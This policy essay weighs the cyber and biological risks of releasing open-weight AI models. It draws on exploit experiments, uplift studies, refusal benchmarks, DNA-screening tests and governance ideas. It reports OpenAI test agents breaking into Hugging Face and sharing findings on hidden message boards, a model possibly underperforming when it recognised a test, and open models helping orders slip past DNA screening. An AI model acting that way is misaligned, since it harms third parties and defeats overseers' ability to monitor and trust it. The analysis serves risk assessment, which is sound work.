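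When defenders find flaws first, they can also help attackers if the repairs are slow to reach users. Everyone can see a repair to an open-source program as soon as the developers add it to the public code, but users remain vulnerable until they receive a new version, an interval security specialists call the patch gap. A repair usually indicates where the flaw was, so a skilled reader can work backwards from it to the flaw, which used to take scarce expertise.

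*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The model succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to open a web page. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that each attack cost about $1,000, and that the model succeeded even though Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had described its fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them.

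A Russian report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), states that each attack took 12 to 48 hours, but that the same approach failed against Chrome even after the team had spent about $100,000. This suggests that good engineering can still make attacks with this model a hundred or more times as expensive, though a better model might succeed.

Mozilla fixed the remaining vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The experiment made Firefox more secure, and outsiders could run it because the weights were public. It also showed that anyone else with $1,000 might have done the same without telling Mozilla.

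### Machines that update late or never

Suppose that 5% of the machines running some program never get updates, and that half of the other vulnerable machines install a repair in each period of *h* days. If attackers need *t* days to build an attack after the repair comes out, the share of machines still vulnerable at that point is

5% + 95% × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Attack ready after | Half of the rest update every | Still vulnerable |
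| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 91% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 53% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 29% |
| 14 days | 12 hours | 5% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from two weeks to a day, defenders have to install patches 14 times faster to keep the same level of protection. Browser makers may come close to that with automatic updates. A hospital may first need to check that a patch won't interfere with its medical equipment, and a better AI model won't shorten that wait much if the hospital still wants a person to approve the patch.

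Faster patching does not help the last 5% of systems. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a commentator, Gallagher, who expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to industrial controls and connected devices. Organisations often don't know which security cameras, door controllers and heating systems they have, and they rarely update them. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) mentions attacks on water utilities in 2026, allegedly with Iranian backing. Such utilities tend to have old equipment and few security staff.

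Most break-ins don't require a new flaw. The consultancy TrustedSec argues in *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* that most organisations suffer mainly from stolen passwords, phishing emails, outdated equipment and flaws for which patches have long existed. This makes spectacular discoveries by AI less important than they seem. But it also means that patching every newly found flaw in major software would leave much of the problem in place, and that an attacker might not need a frontier model to exploit it. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

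### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected defenders could search important software for unknown flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the members.

By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including 271 in Firefox, according to SecureWorld. The project clearly succeeded at finding flaws, but its value as protection is less certain, because developers must still repair the flaws and users must install the repairs. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, according to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's post. That was natural at the start, but if each of 10,000 flaws took two days to confirm and repair, the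 work would take one developer about 90 years. Many of the developers needed for it don't work for the companies in the project.

The head start lasted 20 weeks, if it ended when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Assuming Commey's baseline rate for adversaries and an average of six months for defenders to deploy protection, a window this long works about 46% of the time. Anthropic couldn't have extended the window by itself, because Z.ai's decision ended it.

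GLM-5.3 could attack every Firefox release that autumn, even though Mozilla is a capable organisation and Mythos Preview had been used on the browser early. The 271 discoveries were still useful, but software changes constantly, and a program may contain far more flaws than one search finds. Searching also leads to repairs, and each public repair can help an attacker who acts during the patch gap. Defenders who find flaws ten times faster therefore need to ship repairs faster too, or they will publish clues for attackers more quickly than they protect users.

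Critics of Glasswing object to who was left out. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies while governments underfund the work of making systems harder to attack. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, in announcing GLM-5.3, likewise said smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools. Both have a point, though small organisations outside Glasswing still benefit whenever Apple or Microsoft fixes a product they use. But a volunteer project that no member depends on gets no benefit unless somebody decides to search its code for vulnerabilities.

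### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

Finding and repairing the flaws went well, but reporting them partly failed. Word of the flaws leaked before the repairs were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). This defence is disruptive, since readers lose the site for a while, but it works immediately and doesn't require a repair.

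Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But nobody had reported the mass attacks that had been predicted, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

We don't know how many sites had installed the repair by then. Large publishers can wake an engineer in the night, but a shop whose website a contractor built six years ago may never hear of the problem, as seems to have happened to many server owners with Heartbleed. The first five days of the PHP emergency are good evidence that the best-prepared defenders can move as fast as attackers, but we can learn little from them about everyone else.

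The effect of open weights is also hard to isolate in this emergency, because defenders made the discovery with models from companies that keep their strongest weights closed, and attackers may have used any model or none. Open-weight models matter mainly because they help people turn a published patch into an attack, as the Firefox experiment showed eight days later.

### When closed models turn defenders away

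The best practical example for supporters of open weights is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Hugging Face investigated it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because leading American models refused to help.

*Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) gives further details from OpenAI's account at the Black Hat security conference. The agents' misbehaviour had developed over months, and in some cases OpenAI didn't learn of the break-ins for weeks. The agents set up hidden message boards where they shared what they had discovered. Lambert thinks competitive pressure keeps the leading labs from watching their models closely enough, and concludes that outsiders need open models to study such failures.

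The incident weakens the assumption that closed models are safe because their developers control them. The attacking models were closed and OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on, but it still noticed the attack late. Hugging Face had already argued in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of tools. The company's business is hosting open models, but its experience in July fits the argument.

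It is weaker support for releasing the most dangerous models. The staff needed to read and interpret a large number of records, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that even though it gained full control in none of the Japanese institute's 41 tasks, so they didn't need a model like GLM-5.3. A developer of closed models could also solve much of the problem by relaxing the filters for approved security teams. The teams would need that approval before an attack, because a company can't wait three days for it during a break-in. Some defenders will also refuse to send evidence of an attack to another company, so they will need a model they can download.

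### What attackers gain from privacy

Attackers value privacy too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy in which different groups break into networks, sell access and handle payments. He argues that no single task holds most of these groups back, so they would gain more from an AI assistant that helps with every stage than from help with any one. They would also benefit from running it where no provider can see them.

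Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude in their attacks. It couldn't have written these accounts if the attackers had used a downloaded model. Saxe worries about GLM-5.2, even though it is weaker than Mythos, because criminals could use it privately while many defenders couldn't use Mythos at all.

This conflicts with the idea that models are safe to release while they remain poor at exploitation, though both views can be partly right. A model at the level of GLM-5.2 probably helps defenders more than attackers with unknown flaws, while also making ordinary crime easier by writing scripts, sorting stolen data and managing several break-ins at once. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the total harm comes from ordinary crime, and if TrustedSec is right, most of it does.

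Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers. They didn't have to buy the data-centre equipment that large models need, so the cost of hardware is a weaker barrier to criminals than to honest users.

### Was the warning exaggerated?

On 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the fears about open-weight models had not come true. GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that had alarmed people in Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

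Lambert returned to the argument at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). By then, people were calling the month "Black October" because so many critical flaws had come to light, including some in PHP and the software platform GitLab. He quotes some of the warnings he had in mind. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

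Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was the wrong word for the expensive, forced change he expected in how the industry works with software. He also pointed out that the Firefox attacker would still have had to lure victims to a malicious page, so a working exploit is only one part of a crime.

The absence of a visible disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals shut down hospitals and banks at will, people would have noticed by October, even if no one could identify the model. Lambert was right to treat the warnings as predictions that events could prove wrong.

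Blanco notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in harm than against a large one, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately. If they could identify the model in one attack out of twenty, there would be a 36% chance that 20 serious attacks with GLM-5.3 produced no attribution. A month is also a short time in which to discover an attack. OpenAI sometimes took weeks to notice break-ins by its own agents, and a careful spy would try to stay hidden for longer.

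Later events don't settle the matter. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). The attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, said the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026). Neither account connects the theft to an open-weight model. Lambert himself considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because it has suffered large thefts for years.

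The surge in disclosed flaws is also ambiguous. Lambert takes it, along with a report that emergency responders were under strain, as a sign that defenders are working hard to repair the internet. That seems right for the flaws that defenders found first, but each of these also adds to the list that slow organisations have to deal with. Anthropic similarly expected, in its April post, that attackers would have the advantage during the transition but that defenders would eventually gain it.

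### When wide access helps defenders

The case for wide access is good when owners can search their software for vulnerabilities before attackers do, and when fixes reach users within hours. Phones, browsers and large cloud services come closest to this. One engineer's fix can protect hundreds of millions of people, and the owner doesn't have to persuade any of them to act. Even there, developers need to shorten the patch gap, for example by shipping security fixes as soon as they become public. Firefox, one of the better-maintained programs, didn't meet that standard in October.

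Publishing a model that finds and repairs flaws but rarely exploits them gives defenders most of what they need. But once a model is about as good at exploitation as GLM-5.3, its release should wait until defenders have had the same ability long enough to install the repairs, which takes most organisations months. Z.ai's selected partners had two weeks, and some of the companies in Glasswing had nearly five months with a comparable model, but the organisations that patch most slowly were mostly outside both programmes.

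Restricting one developer's model doesn't achieve that delay when another developer is close behind. Uren (2026) drew this conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He inferred that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. If so, governments can improve security more by funding repairs, replacement equipment and shared security staff than by arguing about a single release.

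Delaying a model's release only postpones the risk to equipment that never receives updates. Its owners have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet before someone uses a cheap model to find and attack it.

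## Biological misuse: what models add and why defence is slow

In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. Nobody can repair human bodies that way, and even Zuckerberg makes a partial exception for biology. The danger of an open release depends on how much the model helps people trying to start an outbreak and how much it helps people trying to stop one. A model that gave attackers no help would be safe to publish even if defence were hopeless, so the evidence on attackers comes first.

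### Written tests

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which covers practical laboratory problems that virologists rarely write down. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

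Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best model of the time scored 43.8%, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Open-weight models have since caught up. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam with twelve other open-weight models:

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
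| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions without images | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Experts found the virology questions without images about as hard as the full set, so the best open-weight models of 2026 have probably overtaken the best closed model of early 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their closed models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anyone can now download models whose knowledge seems at least as extensive.

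Most of these models also refuse only a minority of dangerous biology questions. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether a model refuses such questions and answers harmless ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the 398 requests that a model should refuse, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. All 13 answered at least 97% of the harmless questions, so stricter refusals needn't get in the way of ordinary biology. But anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did in its own test of gpt-oss.

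Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", largely because comparable open-weight models could already do as much. Meta made a similar comparison in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where an open-weight programming model performed at or below the level of its open peers. The baseline for this marginal-risk argument is now higher. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so the developer of a fourteenth model that also beat them could still call the added risk negligible.

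### Novices at a computer

Testing a model on written questions doesn't measure whether an attacker could ask it the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as philosophy and English, answered many written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The team randomly assigned each of the other 47, who could program, to one of these two conditions, usually for a single long task. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

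Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the range they give with that figure is for an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices improved from 10% to 41% and scored higher than the experts.

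The novices often did worse with a model's help than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25% and the models scored 49%, so people were discarding good answers. The models also didn't help on one long virology task, where people without them did slightly better (58% against 53%). Everyone had received the most important scientific paper at the start of that task. Models may help novices partly by finding the right source, which matters less to someone who already has it.

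UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that novices' odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult piece of virology were 4.7 times higher with models than with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is true only if success is rare. If 10% of novices succeed without a model, this increase in odds means that 34% succeed with one. If 40% succeed without a model, 76% succeed with one, which is less than twice as many.

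Models can also do some of the computer work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that mix biology with programming. Paid experts spent a total of 175 hours attempting the same tasks without AI. The experts' average scores were between 20% and 33%, and every model beat the median expert on every task. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because some of the experts' errors were in their code, and a real group could give the biology and the programming to different people.

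The results change when researchers ask for a complete plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest studies of this kind, run for Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 139 in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some participants used an unreleased model, some used ordinary internet search, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which method had produced each one, and nobody carried out any part of them.

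In biology, the model gave no material help. The expert panels' lowest average estimates of a model-assisted plan's chance of success were 7% for releasing the agent and 2.6% for causing mass casualties. The bar for "material" was high, because a difference had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. A smaller benefit would have counted as none. But the model met the bar for radiological weapons, so the method can detect help when there is enough of it. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer met the bar.

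Of these trials, only Reflection AI's gave novices open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

That conclusion goes further than the trial allows. No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial can't measure what either model added. It was also very small. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would include no such novice about 35% of the time. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, 85% of the group's total. Reflection treats this score as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing averages, but the best few users matter more than the typical one when millions of people can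 download a model.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

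Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. On the one central task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through almost every stage. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

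The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% would finish without models and 40% with them. At the actual completion rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

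The participants' experience helps explain the gap between written scores and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner may not know which facts matter. Beginners also can't easily tell when an answer is wrong, and the models often got details of one central task wrong. Much of the remaining difficulty is manual skill, such as keeping equipment sterile and noticing when something has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with the models lost some faith in them, while those without them became more confident that the models would have helped.

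*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a smaller pilot study with Los Alamos staff who had never done such work. It was based on the same idea, that untrained people usually lack skill more than knowledge. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials in both trials, so neither covered the earlier problem of getting them. On the other hand, a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit somebody with training.

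Machines may eventually replace some of the manual skill. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble harmless DNA. A person loaded the programs and passed error messages back to the model, and all three attempts worked. Someone still had to buy, supply and set up the robot, and it did one routine job out of the many that an attack would require.

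### Newer models and better-trained users

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. A simple calculation suggests that we can't safely assume either that the trial's result is out of date or that the next trial will come out the same way.

Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and that success at one doesn't affect the others:

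| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a model raises a novice's chance of completing each step from 60% to 75%, success in the whole project becomes nine times as likely, but a trial with 150 people might not detect the difference because nearly everyone still fails. Another improvement of the same size would make success common. Trials of complete projects may therefore show almost no effect for years, then a large one within a generation or two of models. This isn't certain, because some steps may depend on skills or materials that no model can supply.

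The results so far are uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares three generations of models whose scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 30% to 38% and then 52%. Their effect on complete plans stayed low and didn't rise steadily. In a trial, a 2025 model nearly doubled participants' scores, but a later model seemed to help less. The later model may have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability, in which case the result understates how much it can help.

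People with training may gain more than novices. Chan and colleagues expect someone with basic university biology to ask better questions and catch more errors. Anthropic's trials before the release of Mythos Preview fit this. With a model's help, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available marks for their written plans, compared with 37% with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. Neither of the laboratory trials included trained biologists, who are fewer than novices but much closer to being able to cause harm.

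Some researchers think the need for hands-on skill is exaggerated. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that the user will succeed, as the 2025 trial showed. But nobody has published a trial of similar size with the models of late 2026, open or closed, and developers are releasing weights in the meantime.

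### The record of bioterrorism

Sceptics can point out that very few people have tried to use biology as a weapon, and that most of them failed. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, made repeated biological attacks that caused no known deaths. It did kill people with a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and someone with that expertise would have had little need for a model's help.

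Terrorists rarely look for the method that would kill the most people. Guns, vehicles and simple bombs are easier to get, and many obvious, easy and terrible attacks have never happened. If hardly anybody wants to start a pandemic, making it easier adds little risk.

The record is more reassuring about motives than about ability. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death but failed at the technical work, which a model might help with. The difficulty may also deter people, in which case more would try if it became easier. The absence of a catastrophic attack so far doesn't rule out a small yearly risk either. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would still be a 61% chance of 50 years without one.

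A 1% chance per year matters for a biological attack, though it hardly would for most crimes. An infectious disease can spread far beyond where somebody releases it, and stopping it takes a long time.

### Why vaccines come late

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in Anthropic's statement of July 2026. He worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

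Covid-19 is a good test of how fast defence can be, because the science went unusually well. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteers received it in March. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December, but vaccines took more than another year to reach most of the world's population.

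Better models would mainly speed up the design, which took days out of eleven months. They could also help with other stages by choosing a more promising design, so that fewer trials fail, or by finding problems in a factory sooner. Chan and colleagues describe protein models that researchers have already used to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. But volunteers still need time to develop immunity and to show any side effects, factories need equipment and ingredients, and somebody has to give the vaccine to each person. Apple can send a software fix to a billion phones overnight, but no health service can vaccinate people that quickly.

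An international coalition has set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that leaves plenty of time for a disease to spread. If 100 people have the disease at the start and the number doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days the number is

100 × 2^(*t*/*d*).

If infections double every week, 100 cases grow to about 2 million in 100 days, compared with about 14,000 if they double every two weeks. Halving the rate of spread therefore leaves about 140 times fewer cases when the vaccine is ready, which is a better reason for optimism about defence than faster vaccine design.

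### Defences that don't depend on the disease

Several measures slow an outbreak before anybody understands it. Health agencies can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and hospital samples, which might reveal an outbreak weeks earlier. If cases double every week, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner means responding to a quarter as many cases. Good reusable masks protect against almost any airborne disease, and governments can store them for years. Ventilation, filters and certain kinds of ultraviolet light remove germs from indoor air even if nobody has detected them.

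Together, masks and clean air can determine whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 60% of those infections. The threshold rises to 80% if each person would infect five others. Masks and clean air might pass the 60% threshold in many workplaces, though probably not in crowded homes, and they do little against diseases that don't spread through the air.

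These defences come closest to patching a computer system before an attack. They would also save lives in natural pandemics and ordinary flu seasons, so they are worth buying even if the sceptics are right about terrorism. But defences such as filters in hospital ventilation systems take years to install. The main obstacles are money and building work, and giving every hospital the best available model would not remove them.

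Wide access to models therefore offsets much less of the danger in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders in biology can use models, but the slow parts of their work are mostly physical. The organisations that design vaccines are also few and easy to identify, so a developer can give them a closed model, including abilities that it withholds from the public. Vaccine production has nothing like the thousands of unknown volunteers who might each find a flaw in software. In Commey's terms, publishing the weights would add little to the harm that defenders prevent, while casual attackers could do far more damage than in most other fields.

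Amodei presented the asymmetry as a worry that rigorous testing before release should settle. Testing can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country can make and distribute vaccines, which would be much the same whichever model a company released.

### Screening DNA orders

An attack is easier to stop before anyone has made the agent. Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a specialist can ask what the DNA is for and refuse the order.

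The company examines the order and the customer, so it doesn't need to know whether the idea came from an open-weight model, a closed one or a library. Screening can therefore still work after the weights of a dangerous model have become public, and it also covers people who use no AI.

Screening DNA orders has several gaps. Not every company screens, and an attacker would presumably choose one that doesn't. A company usually can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Some laboratories have small machines that make DNA, so there may be no order to check. Screening also doesn't prevent an insider from taking a dangerous agent from a laboratory, or someone from finding one in nature.

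The gap most closely connected with AI is that screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known dangers. Chan and colleagues warn that design tools can produce sequences that look quite different but might do the same thing. Companies can respond with software that predicts what a sequence does, and AI can help them build it. This part of biological defence does resemble cybersecurity, since one improvement to the software can protect every company that installs it.

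Open release still puts more pressure on DNA screening. One ABC-Bench task measures whether a model can get an order past screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, while the two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, almost never refused. In Reflection's later version of the test, the best open-weight model scored 46%. Both teams used only software and ordered no DNA, so the scores don't show that a real company would have made the sequences. They do suggest that screeners should test their systems against open-weight models, which is easier because the weights are public.

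### Biological design models

Most of the evidence so far concerns general models that people talk to. Scientists also use specialised models trained on proteins or DNA to propose new biological sequences. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Researchers have used the Evo models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study reports doing the same for a new human pathogen.

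Design models might help experts do something new, whereas chatbots might help beginners do things experts can already do. The user of a design model has to know what to ask for and how to build and test the result. Design models also have great medical value, and many are already public. In one survey of 57 leading biological AI tools, 61.5% of those the surveyors considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

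The developers of Evo 2 left the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people out of its training data. Developers of language models can filter training data in the same way, but the filtering seems to have been easier to undo in Evo 2. Another team trained the published model on data from 110 such viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability. Virus sequences are short and many are in public databases, so a skilled person can collect them easily. Withholding the data is still useful because it makes the model less dangerous as released. It would protect better if the most hazardous data were also harder to get, or if the developer kept the weights and controlled who could train the model further.

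### The argument for accepting the deaths

In 2025, a writer on AI safety weighed the harms and benefits of releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. The writer estimated that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had the same ability. The writer still decided not to oppose their release.

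Nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The writer guessed that release would raise the yearly chance of one like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of the 100,000 must come from a larger increase or from deadlier pandemics. Both depend on how many moderately competent people would try to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows.

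The writer thought release would be a mistake on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year amount to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to make the world economy about 0.1% to 1% larger than only hosting the model would, which seemed unlikely to the writer.

The case for tolerating release is that it could reduce a larger danger, which is that AI systems one day take control from humanity. The writer put the chance of this at about 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and how to make them safe, and they show the public what AI can do. If this made a takeover even slightly less likely, it could save more people than the pandemics would kill.

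The larger toll, 20 percent of the world's population, is about 1.7 billion people. If the open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for three years, they would need to lower that toll by only about one part in 5,500 to break even. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether it is a reduction. Open weights may also help people build more powerful AI sooner, as the writer conceded, and raising the toll by one part in 5,500 would double the losses from the open models.

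The writer therefore didn't campaign for release either, and saw it as an aggressive step for one company to take alone. But the writer thought people worried mainly about AI takeover shouldn't use their political influence to fight release at this level of ability. That view would change if models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably if they could help develop new biological weapons. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely has no reason to accept the bargain.

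Critics replied that outside safety researchers worked mostly with smaller open-weight models and rarely used the largest. The writer expected this to change as tools improved. But if the critics are right, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing only small models with virology removed from their training data. Removing virology from small models would lose them less business, because few customers want a small model for biology. Giving approved researchers deeper access to closed models would also provide much of the benefit.

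## Rules and agreements that could change the incentives

Hardin expected a shared resource to fail unless somebody owned it or a government forced its users to hold back. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many that lasted without either, including pastures, forests and irrigation canals that villagers had managed for centuries. In Törbel, Switzerland, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the shared mountain pasture as they could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine.

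Ostrom also studied commons that failed, and listed the conditions shared by those that lasted. Three of these conditions matter most here: people know who may use the resource, somebody monitors its use, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.

### Which of Ostrom's conditions hold

The members are fairly easy to identify because few companies can train a frontier model, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. But the group grows after a release, because anyone with the weights and enough money can train the model further.

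A public release of model weights is easy to detect, and outsiders usually test an important model within weeks. But if they find that it is dangerous, the copies people have already downloaded can't be recalled. Useful monitoring therefore has to happen before the release, when only the developer has the model.

Graduated penalties are poorly suited to releases of model weights. A small first fine makes sense when the first offence does little damage, but a single release could do most of the damage at once. Also, no authority can fine both American and Chinese labs.

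The villagers lived off the pasture and suffered if it failed, but AI labs bear little of the harm they cause. MIT Sloan reports a survey in which AI experts judged that the people likely to suffer most have little power to prevent the harm. Slattery, one of the researchers, therefore thinks laws or treaties may be necessary. Labs could try to agree among themselves, but they might need a government's permission because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on what they will sell.

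In the earlier notation, a lab releases a model's weights when its gain *g* exceeds *s* × *H*, its share of the harm. A rule can reduce the gain, increase the share, reduce the harm, or take the decision away from the lab.

### Why a ban on use misses attackers

In July 2026, some US officials wanted to punish Chinese developers for allegedly distilling American models. Tech Policy Press describes suggestions of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using these models.

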